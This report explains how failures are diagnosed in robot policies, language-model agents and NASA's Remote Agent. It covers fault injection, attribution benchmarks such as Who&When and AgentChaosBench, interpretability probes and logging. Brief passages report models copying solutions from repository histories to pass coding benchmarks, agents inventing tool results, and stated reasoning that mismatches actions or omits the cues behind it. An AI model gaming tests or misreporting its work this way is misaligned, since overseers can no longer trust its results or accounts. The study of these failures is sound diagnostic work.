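Freezing the camera image did more physical harm than blacking it out, and would also be harder to detect early. With the wrist camera frozen, the arm's commanded direction was almost identical to its direction with a working camera in the first 20 steps, but unrelated to it by steps 50 to 79. A detector of erratic plans would therefore have little to detect at first. A novelty check that looks at one image at a time might also miss the fault, because a frozen frame is an ordinary image.

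Camera blackout is more relevant to the dropped cup. When the wrist image went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4 per cent of runs with proprioception and 29 per cent without it. For GR00T, the figures were 7 and 43 per cent. Under blackout, the policies switched more often between "close" and "open" commands. The log could then contain an "open" command sent while the object was in mid-air, which the table of causes lists as a sign of a network fault, even though the camera had failed. To rule out a camera failure, engineers need the images that reached the policy as well as its commands.

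Jo and colleagues tested how joint faults affect the learned policy π0.5 on the LIBERO benchmark. Locking one joint reduced its success rate from 96.6 to 48.4 per cent, averaged over the seven joints. The rate fell to zero when the locked joint was one that mainly moves the arm up and down, but only to 86.9 per cent when it was one near the hand. Raising a joint's friction to 150 times normal reduced the average to 61.4 per cent, even though the arm could still reach every position the tasks required.

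They also trained an encoder, a small network that takes recent joint movements as input, to detect whether a joint was faulty and identify which one. When they plotted its output, the runs formed separate groups by affected joint, even with high friction, which the training had not included. The encoder does not use the camera images, so it isolates a fault in the arm without assessing whether the policy interpreted the scene correctly.

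Knowing which joint had failed was not enough to raise the success rate. A conventional method that was given the locked joint's identity and adjusted the other joints to compensate had a success rate of 46.8 per cent, slightly lower than with no correction. The method of Jo and colleagues reached 55.2 per cent. It uses the encoder's output to adjust the policy's commands and keep the arm near the path a healthy arm would have taken.

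In another test, they ran the arm with a locked joint for some time, then released the joint and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task, even though the arm was healthy again. An investigator who starts a replay from a state reached after a long lock will see the policy fail on a nominal plant, and may wrongly conclude that the controller caused the original failure. The replay has to start from a state before the joint locked.

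*CAPABLE* (2026) estimates what each joint can still do from its past commands and responses. It needs no fault labels and can be applied to a joint whose failure was absent from training. *Residual Fault Adaptation for Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation Under Runtime Joint Faults* (2026) tests a similar correction on a real robot hand turning a cube. Each faulted trial has ten seconds before the fault, ten during it and ten after it, so the time of onset is known exactly. Both systems aim to keep the robot working, so unless engineers also log the corrections, a deteriorating joint could stay hidden, as the chiller's faulty sensor did under BCOOLER.

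*ActFovea* (2026) uses the method closest to the tank's residuals. It checks whether the motion in the camera image agrees with the joint readings and the commanded actions. If the wrist has moved ten centimetres and its camera image hasn't changed, the image is stale, whatever the policy is doing. In tests with frozen images, the method brought the robot to a safe stop in every trial. It also raised task success by 7.0 percentage points when the actions drifted and by 9.8 points when the images arrived late. A camera knocked out of place before the run would be harder to detect this way, like the constant offset in the tank's gauge.

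### Explaining a failure from the record

Some systems try to explain failures in words. An early example is REFLECT, which Zeyi Liu, Arpit Bahety and Shuran Song published in 2023. It summarises the robot's sensor record as text and has a language model explain what went wrong. AHA (2024), a vision-language model, produces an explanation directly from a sequence of images. According to *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (2026), earlier models trained for this purpose assume a fixed list of failure modes, so their explanations amount to choosing a category.

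Failure categories often describe the symptom. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) uses four: a position error, a weak grip, a gripper forced open and a gripper that closes late. These help choose a correction, but a video of a gripper opening too soon looks the same whether the policy commanded it or the gripper failed. *ProTracer* (2026) adds the robot's proprioceptive signals to the video, mainly to find the earliest moment at which the run went wrong.

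In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) measured which sensors can reveal which cause of failure. In their simulation, one robot hand turns a key while the other pushes a door. They ran 758 attempts on 17 doors. In each attempt, a scripted controller introduced one error, such as not inserting the key far enough, pushing too weakly or moving one hand late. The researchers determined the cause of each failure from the recorded state of the mechanism, so they did not have to rely on anyone's interpretation of the video.

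The torque sensor on the hand holding the key distinguished a slipped key from a push that was too weak with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.77 for the front camera. A force sensor on the pushing hand was no better than guessing. It also could not detect a delay in the other hand, so a robot relying on it would push harder when the problem was timing. The joint positions of both arms almost perfectly identified which hand was late, but this result depended on the experiment's fixed schedule. When the two arms started at random times, joint positions, commands and images all had an AUC of 0.65 or less.

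Some causes could not be identified. Each door opened only above a hidden force threshold. If the key hand was late, no passive sensor could show whether the push would also have been too weak, because the door could not respond to it. In replays, repairing a single named cause fixed 211 of 386 failures within two tries. A simpler rule checked only whether the two hands had acted at the same time, made the matching repair, and corrected both timing and force if that failed. This rule fixed 297 failures, as many as a diagnosis that was always correct.

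Bonin and colleagues also asked the vision-language model Qwen3-VL which hand was late. Its AUC for the key hand ranged from 0.47 to 0.98 depending on how they worded the question. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state scored about 0.98 for either hand, so its internal state contained the information even when its answers did not reflect it. The experiment introduced only errors in the controller's movements, so it does not show whether such a model could recognise a worn pad or a faulty motor.

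The level of detail in the log matters as much as the explainer. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) tested AI agents that revise a robot's policy after watching it fail. In a tool-hanging task, an agent with feedback only on whole episodes kept attributing the failures to the final reach, and its revised policies succeeded in 7 per cent of new trials. When the log recorded the state and result of each meaningful step, success rose to 90 per cent. Logging every movement gave only 45 per cent, because it left out decisions that involve no movement, such as judging where the tool is.

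Repeated trials can provide evidence that a single record lacks. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (2026) keeps the grasp fixed and runs the rest of the task several times with small variations. The success rate then helps train a model to classify whether the grasp or the later movement caused the failure. If the arm repeatedly dropped the cup with one grasp but never with another, that would suggest the grasp was at fault. If worn pads made every grasp slip, the same procedure could misattribute the hardware fault to the choice of grasp.

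### Looking inside the policy

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) builds them for VLAs by masking different parts of the visual input and measuring how much the predicted action changes. *ActGaze* (2026) traces the same idea to earlier work on image classifiers and game-playing agents.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain trained agents and found many of the explanations subjective and impossible to disprove. They then tested claims about Atari agents by changing the game, and concluded that saliency maps are better for suggesting explanations than for establishing them. For example, if a map highlights a cup's handle, an engineer might suppose that the policy uses the handle to aim. The engineer could test that by moving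 the handle in a simulator and keeping everything else unchanged.

Suh and colleagues made parts of the scene invisible to one camera without changing the physics. Hiding the robot's fingers from the wrist camera reduced the π0.5 policy's success rate to 25.3 per cent, while hiding them from the scene camera made little difference. Such tests show which information the policy depends on, but not why a particular attempt failed.

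A probe is a simple classifier that looks for a specific fact in a network's internal activity. If a probe can read the cup's correct position while the hand goes elsewhere, the error probably arose after perception. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes recovered the link between the instruction and the scene more than 99 per cent of the time. The paper infers that the problem lies later, in how the network produces actions. The late-hand experiment is a reason for caution, since a fact can be present in a network without influencing its output.

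Researchers can check that influence by changing the internal activity. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another, to study how π0.5 and GR00T process altered instructions. Another method, steering, strengthens or weakens a chosen internal direction while the robot runs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identified directions linked to speed and movement, and used them to change a robot's behaviour without retraining.

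*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods with failure detection. Its system, MIND, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the policy's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. MIND labels a feature with a fact, such as "gripper near the bowl", and the label counts as valid only if the fact is true at least 90 per cent of the time the feature is active in new runs.

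The feature names can distinguish two errors that look the same to an observer. Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl. If the feature for closing the gripper is active but the feature for being near the bowl is not, MIND reports that the policy closed the gripper too early, not that it misjudged the bowl's position.

Steering, which means forcing a feature to a high value, confirmed that many of the features affect movement. In OpenVLA, steering moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 movement features. In π0.5, it moved the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction, so an engineer who strengthened the "right" feature to correct a leftward drift would have made the drift worse.

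In detecting failures on simulated π0.5 runs, MIND had an AUC of 0.991, against 0.988 for a monitor that used all the activity without names. It raised false alarms on 3 per cent of successful runs, compared with the monitor's 6 per cent. Its explanations were much less reliable. A language model turned the record of named features into a short note, which gave the correct type of failure for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A fixed rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the limited set of task phases that the names cover. In one task on a real arm, the notes were right for 3 of the 8 failures that the researchers could score.

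The simulated failures with π0.5 came from moving and rotating objects, not from breaking a camera or a joint. The features describe what the policy represents, which may differ from the facts. With the knocked camera, the feature for "gripper near the cup" could be active while the hand was 2.6 centimetres off, and the note might describe a normal approach. Finding the fault would still require a check like ActFovea's or the fixed mark on the table.

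### Explanations that help people choose a recovery

The person who has to help a stuck robot at home may have no technical knowledge of it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, studied which explanations help such people with fault recovery. An earlier version, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), describes an experiment with a pick-and-place robot. The experiment compared explanations of the failed action alone with explanations that also gave its context, and measured whether non-experts understood the fault and chose the right recovery.

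An explanation that gives only the failed action might be "the robot could not lift the cup", while one that adds context might be "the robot could not lift the cup because another object is blocking it". People who received the context chose the right recovery significantly more often than those who received only the action or no explanation. The context tells a person whether to clear the table, clean the gripper or have the robot try a different grip. It helps only if the stated reason is correct. If the stated reason is a blocked cup but the real cause is a worn pad, the person will clear the table and the robot will drop the cup again.

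## Language-model agents and broken environments

Faults in language-model agents are hard to trace, even though the agents leave a detailed written record. An agent writes down its reasons as it works, whereas a robot arm needs extra software to explain a failure in words, and nearly everything the agent does passes through text that other software can store. But the agent's account can be the same whether the agent or its environment failed, and programs that read the full record still identify the wrong step as the source of the failure more often than not.

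A language-model agent is a large language model, like those behind chatbots, that acts by calling tools, which are functions that search the web, edit a file or place an order. The controller is the model together with its prompt (its standing instructions) and its scaffold, the ordinary code that passes text between the model and the tools and decides when a run ends. The plant is whatever the agent acts on, such as a code base, a customer database or a machine. Tools that read data are the sensors, and tools that change the plant are the actuators.

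### One wrong order, four causes

Suppose an agent that keeps a shop stocked is told to order 50 packs of coffee filters whenever fewer than 20 are available. It writes "12 packs left, below the minimum, ordering 50" and places the order. The shelf actually holds 62 packs, 12 of them reserved for a customer, so 50 are available and no order was needed.

The stock tool may have returned a saved (cached) answer that was a week out of date. Or the tool may have returned the right figures, and the model may have mistaken the 12 reserved packs for the whole stock. The scaffold may have truncated the tool's answer so that the model saw only the last number. Or the model may have made up the figure without calling the tool.

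| Log entry | Stale cache | Model misreads | Scaffold cuts the answer | Model invents the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated reason | 12 left | 12 left | 12 left | 12 left |
| Order sent | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Answer the tool returned | 12 on hand | 62 on hand, 12 reserved | 62 on hand, 12 reserved | No call |
| Text the model received | 12 on hand | 62 on hand, 12 reserved | 12 | Nothing |
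| Database at that moment | 62 on hand, 12 reserved | 62 on hand, 12 reserved | 62 on hand, 12 reserved | 62 on hand, 12 reserved |

The stale cache is an interface fault, and the other three are controller faults. A reader cannot distinguish the four using only the first two rows. The third and fourth rows separate the three controller faults, for the same reason that the tank's log needed both the value the gauge sent and the value the network received. With a stale cache, those two rows look like a healthy run with low stock, and only the database shows the error.

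The last row also has to date from the time of the order. If an investigator calls the stock tool again the next day, the cache may have refreshed and the tool may return 62. Without a stored copy of the original answer, it would then look as though the model misread good data.

### Benchmarks that look for the agent's mistake

Developers usually look for the cause of a failed run by reading its log. In automated failure attribution, another language model, called the judge, reads the log instead. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, Who&When. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) credits Who&When with first formalising the task. The benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles take turns. The agents had to answer real-world questions that often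 required searching the web.

Three experts spent 84 hours in total reading the logs and naming the responsible agent, the step and the reason. Each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of the labels, which they settled by discussion.

In Who&When, annotators label the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the shop, cancelling the order would have prevented the failure even when the cache was stale. An annotator who counts that order as a mistake therefore blames the agent for acting on the figure it was given. If the annotator doesn't count it, there is nothing to label, because every label has to name an agent.

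Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the judge. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5 per cent correct, and going step by step was best for naming the step, with 14.2 per cent. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would get about 21 per cent of the agents and 12 per cent of the steps, so the judge was much better than chance at naming the agent but barely better at naming the step.

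Long logs make it harder for the judge to find the right step. Most of the systems took at most 10 steps, but one hand-built system had logs of up to 130 steps. On that system, the judge named the right agent in up to 55 per cent of cases and the right step in no more than 9 per cent. On the longest logs, step accuracy was close to zero.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a judge gets credit for naming the right agent even if it picks the wrong one of that agent's turns. Both scores are higher in newer tests, but the gap remains. When GPT-4o went step by step, it averaged about 32 per cent for the agent and 14 per cent for the step. In *DeFA* (2026), three different models using the same method named the right agent in 41 to 47 per cent of the Who&When cases and the exact step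 in 22 to 27 per cent. They came within three steps in about 60 per cent of cases, which may be close enough for a developer who then reads that part of the log.

Attributions that are too unreliable to diagnose a single incident can still be useful when aggregated over many. All three of the original methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure in the hand-built system, so a developer could have used any of them to decide which agent to improve first.

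Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, labelled every error in a trace, whether or not it decided the outcome. Four annotators with experience in software engineering found 841 errors in 148 traces. Of the eight models tested as judges, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the type and the location of an error right 18 per cent of the time on research questions and 5 per cent on coding tasks. Many traces were very long, and three of the models could not process the coding traces.

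The third early resource is MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes that Mert Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the modes as problems of system design, misalignment between agents, and gaps in checking the result. A language model can apply the labels fairly well. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)*, OpenAI's o1 was first calibrated against human experts, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and then labelled 1,242 traces.

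### Errors planted in advance

Hand labels are slow to make and partly a matter of opinion, so newer benchmarks use fault injection. *ReCast* (2026) describes the largest of these, Who&When Pro. Its developers took successful runs, introduced one error into each, and kept the 12,326 that then failed. Because they placed each error themselves, they know which agent and step caused the failure.

Most injected errors are harmless, so it matters to keep only the runs that failed. In the tests in *VERSE* (2026), 35.7 per cent of injected faults turned a successful run into a failure. Among faults in the agent's context, the text it had in view, 6.7 per cent did.

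*VERSE* also reports results for its diagnosis program on 1,354 traces with one known fault each. The program's first choice of fault type was right in 62.0 per cent of cases. It named the exact step where the fault occurred in 36.9 per cent and came within one step in 57.3 per cent. Some faults were much easier to locate than others. The program found the exact step 95.6 per cent of the time when the injected fault was a corrupted tool argument.

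The program's most confident attributions, which made up 45 per cent of the total, were right 95 per cent of the time. A developer could accept those and examine the rest by hand.

Planted errors can leave marks that natural errors don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found such marks in Who&When Pro. Judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but they had learned to look for the place where one agent's reasoning stopped. When the auditors added task-related reasoning after that place, the judges' accuracy fell by up to 99 points. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural errors, a simple classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1. It did better than GPT-4.1 on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones, so its overall score depended on the proportion of each.

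### Faults planted in the environment

The errors in these benchmarks are mostly the agent's own. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead kept the agents the same and broke their environment. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, has five applications, including one that writes database queries and one that screens job candidates. Software between the agents and their tools injected ten types of fault, such as a tool error, a 15-second delay, an altered result, or a task sent to the wrong agent. Every faulty run has a matching clean run with the same input and model, which shows that the environment caused the difference.

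The best judge, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the type of fault correctly in 24.8 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for guessing. It identified the right component in 31 per cent and got both right in 22 per cent. It also correctly identified 22 of the 25 clean runs, so it was not reporting faults indiscriminately.

The average covers wide variation between fault types. When a tool returned an explicit error, the correct fault type was among the judge's top three guesses in 24 of 25 cases. It was there in 4 of 25 cases for altered results and 1 of 25 for a safety check that wrongly let a request through. Letting a judge compare the faulty run with the clean one helped with faults that change the size or timing of a result. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, it raised detection of oversized responses by 55 points and of slow tools by 35. For altered results, detection fell by 5 to 15 points.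 Without knowledge of the facts, the judge had no way to tell a plausible wrong answer from a right one.

With this benchmark included, the place each one gives to environment faults looks like this:

| Benchmark | Material | Origin of the labels | Place for environment faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 failures | Experts read the logs | None; every label names an agent |
| MAST | 1,242 traces | A language model, calibrated against experts | None of the three groups |
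| TRAIL | 841 errors in 148 traces | Annotators read the traces | One group of three, rarely used |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 failures | Errors planted in successful runs | None among the kinds of error it covers |
| AgentChaosBench | 250 faulty runs, 25 clean | Faults planted in the environment | All ten types |

TRAIL's group, called system execution errors, covers problems such as missing access keys, rate limits and services that are down. Deshpande and colleagues found few of these errors but consider them important because agents often can't recover from them. Of the five, only TRAIL has both kinds of fault in the same traces. On the other four, a judge can get a perfect score without deciding whether the agent or its environment was at fault, which is what the shop's owner needs to know.

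### Whether the agent notices

The agent is usually the first to see a bad result, and it could report the problem before anybody needs to investigate. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how often agents do this. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a trading interface and vehicle controls. In each faulty trial, the test software injected one fault. A tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if somebody had renamed it, or returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20 to 60 per cent.

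The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but only in 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. The second figure overstates detection, because the agents also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials with no injected fault. An extra instruction to check each result made no difference to detection. The results combine all the environments, so they don't show whether agents do better or worse with a vehicle than with files.

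Models trained to reason at length before acting were 9.3 percentage points less likely to notice a fault than ordinary models from the same developer, but 10.4 points more likely to change their plan afterwards. These differences had no net effect on how often the models completed the task as they would have without the fault.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the test equipment and the environment before blaming an agent. Investigators can do this by rerunning the task and changing only the agent, the scaffold or the environment, much like swapping the controller and plant. But in Kraishan's clean runs, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time. A single rerun that ends differently is therefore weak evidence about the part that changed, so investigators need to repeat each combination. If the evidence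 still fits several causes, the guide advises recording the case as unresolved.

### Broken tests counted as agent failures

The largest measured cases of environment faults blamed on agents come from coding benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from open-source software projects. The agent gets the code and a description of something to fix, and hidden tests check its fix. In control terms, the tests are a sensor that reports to the supervisor but not to the agent. If the tests wrongly reject a correct fix, the benchmark records it as the agent's failure.

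In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required implementation details that weren't in the description. For example, one set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. One problem's description covered a single defect in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. A further 5.1 per cent had other serious flaws.

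The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which were those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct fixes are one reason a model keeps failing, so they were bound to be overrepresented in this group. About 82 problems were flawed, which is 16.4 per cent of the full 500. That is the minimum for the whole benchmark, since the audit left out the other 362 problems. Their tests are less likely to reject correct work, because o3 regularly passed them, but they could accept faulty work.

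OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which covered all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, confirmed 200, or 27.4 per cent of the total. Software engineers, working five to a task, confirmed 249, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public set was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The estimate would be too low if the filter missed many broken tasks. A separate audit, in the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 per cent of the cases unsolvable. That category is narrower than OpenAI's, which also includes tasks with tests that are too lenient.

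Some broken tasks produce passes rather than false failures. The best models passed 80.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. If about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, the broken tasks that these models passed make up at least a tenth of the total. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes. A fault in the environment can also make a model look better than it is by letting it pass without doing the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' edit histories.

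Broken tasks can also distort the attribution benchmarks built on them. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) presents 486 hand-labelled failures, 86 of them from SWE-bench Pro. Three annotators looked for the agent's earliest mistake that caused each failure, but no such mistake exists if a flawed test rejected a correct fix. This may be one reason the annotators agreed less on the coding failures than on the others (0.67 against 0.91, corrected for chance), though the coding traces were also four times as long, which could account for the difference by itself.

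### The agent's own account

An agent's stated reasoning can reveal things that its actions don't. In one SWE-bench Verified problem, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it. Judging by the code alone, it could have guessed luckily or read the project carefully. But its reasoning included a note that the parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 of the software, which showed that the model had memorized the real fix from its training data. In the shop, "12 packs left" also rules out some explanations, such as the agent having the wrong minimum.

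This evidence is much more useful for suggesting a cause than for ruling one out. As Kraishan recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer that came from a cue the text never mentions. Chen and colleagues found the same in newer reasoning models, which only sometimes acknowledged the hints that had influenced them. If GPT-5.2 had not mentioned the version number, it might still have used it to solve the problem.

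The reasoning can also be wrong about what the agent does next. In one of TRAIL's traces, the agent said it would call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code only printed the task. A developer who trusted that statement would look for a fault in a search that never ran. MAST has a category for such mismatches between reasoning and action, and *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists its frequency as 13.2 per cent.

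Human and machine labels of an agent's words also differ. Kraishan first tried to sort the agents' reactions into three groups: no reaction, acknowledging a problem, and noticing something odd but explaining it away. When a language model and a human labelled the same trials, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.47. It rose to 0.69 when they labelled only whether the agent treated the result as a problem. An investigator who reads a trace to decide whether the agent "knew" about a fault is making a judgement more like the three-way sorting, which was the less reliable of the two.

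Investigators can test an agent's stated reason the same way they test a claim based on a saliency map, by changing the input it refers to. For the shop agent, they could run the model several times on the same text with the stock level changed from 12 to 62. If it still orders 50 packs, the stock level did not drive the order, even if the agent wrote that it did.

### Records the agent does not write

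That test requires the exact text the model received, not the agent's summary of it. Deshpande and colleagues list invented tool results among the errors agents make. An invented result can look ordinary in the agent's account, so exposing it requires checking a separate log, which will have no matching call.

The natural place for this log is the connection between the scaffold and the tools, where both fault-injection studies put their software. A recorder there can store each request, the tool's full answer and the time, and the scaffold can add the text it passed to the model. The agent should not be able to edit these files, because a faulty agent could damage the evidence about itself, even by accident, for example while clearing a full disk.

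Logging the answers also preserves evidence that might otherwise be lost. To label some of the Who&When failures, the experts had to visit the websites the agent had used to check whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. A site can change between the run and the visit, just as the shop's cache can refresh.

Even a complete log of the tool's answers would not reveal the stale cache, because the log would only show the wrong number the tool returned. As with the tank's gauge, finding the error requires a second source, in this case a direct reading from the database. Taking a reading before every action would use a lot of resources in a large system, but an operator could reserve it for actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo.

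Complete logs are too long for routine reading. The typical AgentChaosBench trace has about 108,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and the largest has about 638,000. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore also produced a short version with one line per event, giving its duration, output size, number of repetitions and first few words. DeepSeek-v4-pro diagnosed faults about as well from the short version, at roughly a ninth of the cost. The first few words may still leave out important ones, such as "reserved" after a 12, so whoever follows up the diagnosis needs access to the full text.

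## Deep Space 1: an agent that diagnosed its spacecraft and then stalled

In May 1999, NASA let software called Remote Agent control Deep Space 1, a spacecraft launched seven months earlier to test new technology. Remote Agent planned its own activities, sent the commands and diagnosed hardware faults. It responded correctly to the failures that engineers simulated. But when a real fault stopped it from sending commands, people on the ground had to find the cause, because it lay in the agent's own code.

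Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) wrote Remote Agent's models of the spacecraft by hand. Because it was not a learned controller, the case has no bearing on bad training or corrupted weights. But the fault was in ordinary code that passes messages and starts each step, and learned controllers also depend on code of this kind, such as the scaffold of a language-model agent.

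### Planner, executive and Livingstone

Operators normally send a spacecraft a list of timed commands. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* explains that Remote Agent instead received high-level goals and made its own plans. One goal was to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours.

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Gamble and colleagues) describes the agent's three main parts. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to turn the goals into a schedule of tasks. The executive broke each task into commands and sent them to the flight software, the conventional programs that operate the hardware. Livingstone, the diagnosis program, compared those commands with the sensor readings and worked out the state of each piece of hardware.

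If the readings did not match the commands, Livingstone reported the most likely failure, and the executive requested a repair from it, such as resending a command or resetting a device. When no repair worked, the executive abandoned the plan, went into standby and requested a new plan from the planner that accounted for the broken part.

### Diagnosis by consistency

The tank's table of signatures had to list every fault in advance, with the readings it would produce. Livingstone worked out equivalent information as it ran, using a model of each component that listed its possible modes and how it behaved in each. A switch on Deep Space 1 had seven modes, including on, off, stuck on, stuck off and unknown. A switch sensor had four: working, stuck on, stuck off and unknown.

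A diagnosis assigns one mode to every component. It is possible only if those modes together are consistent with the commands sent and the readings received, so engineers call the method consistency-based diagnosis. Livingstone picked the most likely of the possible diagnoses.

Suppose the executive commands the camera's switch off, but the switch sensor still reads "on". A current sensor on the same line shows whether the camera is drawing power. Livingstone does not see the exact current, because monitoring software first reduces it to "zero" or "non-zero". Suppose also that the switch sticks on once in 1,000 commands, that each sensor is faulty 2 times in 1,000, and that a faulty current sensor may read anything. (These figures are only for illustration.)

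| Diagnosis | Switch sensor should read | Current sensor should read | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off, both sensors sound | Off | Zero | 0.995 |
| Switch stuck on, both sensors sound | On | Non-zero | 0.001 |
| Switch off, switch sensor stuck on | On | Zero | 0.002 |
| Switch stuck on, current sensor faulty | On | Either | 0.000002 |
| Switch off, both sensors faulty | On | Either | 0.000004 |

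The reading "on" rules out the first row. If the current is non-zero, the third row is ruled out too, and a stuck switch is 250 times as likely as two faulty sensors. If the current is zero, the second row is ruled out instead, and a stuck switch sensor is 500 times as likely as the next candidate. Without the current sensor, Livingstone would still diagnose a stuck switch sensor, but the odds would be only two to one.

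The 12 switches and 12 switch sensors in the real model allow more than 200 million billion combinations of modes, far too many to check. Livingstone therefore tried combinations in order of likelihood and used each contradiction to skip others. In the example, the reading "on" lets the program discard at once every diagnosis in which the switch has turned off and its sensor works, whatever the other components are doing. The method can also find several faults at the same time.

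The engineers left out distinctions that would not change the response. A switch may stick because its driver has failed or because a heavy current has welded it, but if the remedy is the same, the model needs only one "stuck" mode. The unknown mode covers failures that nobody foresaw. It is compatible with any reading, so Livingstone could report that a component had failed without identifying how. The most likely diagnosis can be wrong, so a version written after the flight tracks several and can return to one that had seemed improbable if later readings support it.

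### The simulated failures

The team could not rely on hardware failing during the experiment, so it gave the agent false monitor readings consistent with each failure. The planner scheduled the scripts that triggered these readings but had no information about what the scripts did.

In the first run, the camera's switch appeared to be stuck on. The agent tried repeatedly to turn the camera off, classed the switch as permanently stuck, and made a new plan with the camera left on. (An earlier version of the test also had operators tell Livingstone that the switch was working again.)

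A second run, on 21 May, included three more failures. In two of them, the agent had to tell a failed device from a failed sensor. Rayman, an engineer on the mission, compared this in SpaceDaily (1999) to a car's engine warning light, which can come on because of a problem with the engine or with the light's own sensor. He said Remote Agent identified the right cause each time. The failed device was probably one from the team's earlier test plans. It stopped communicating over the spacecraft's data bus, and the agent could restore it by resetting the electronics that connected it.

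The last failure was a thruster stuck off. The spacecraft strayed from its intended orientation, and Livingstone could infer from the direction of the error that one of a particular pair of thruster valves had stuck closed. It could not determine which one, but switching to a different set of thrusters solved the problem in either case.

These tests checked Livingstone's reasoning more than its models. The false readings matched failures already in the models, so the tests do not show whether a real stuck switch would have produced the same readings.

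### A missing engine command

The first run began at 11:04 Pacific time on 17 May. Telemetry soon showed the planner running into many more dead ends than an identical planner had on the ground the day before. The spacecraft held a different file of asteroids to photograph, so its planner was solving a slightly different problem, but the team believed that conditions were practically the same and was worried. Comparing a controller with a copy, as in the replay of the tank's network, reveals a controller fault only if both receive the same data.

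The run then went well for most of a day, but at about 7:00 on 18 May the ion engine was still thrusting after the agent should have shut it down. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, report that the spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. A normally running engine is not in itself a sign of a fault, but the team could tell that the shutdown was overdue because it had prepared a file of the commands it expected Remote Agent to send.

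Several faults could have left the engine on, and each would have left a different record.

| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| The engine did not obey the command | A shutdown command, with the engine still on |
| The report of the shutdown got lost | A gap in the numbering of the telemetry packets |
| The whole agent crashed | No more heartbeats from any part |
| The agent abandoned its plan | A plan failure, then standby and a request for a new plan |
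| The executive skipped one command | Later steps of the plan starting as usual |
| The executive stopped executing the plan | Signs of life from the agent, but no further steps |

Remote Agent's parts regularly sent heartbeats, short messages showing that they were still running, in the spacecraft's ordinary telemetry. The agent reported each significant event in a separate stream, including plan steps that started or finished, changes in Livingstone's diagnoses, and messages between its parts or with the flight software. These reports averaged 10 bits per second, out of the roughly 4,000 the spacecraft could send at the time.

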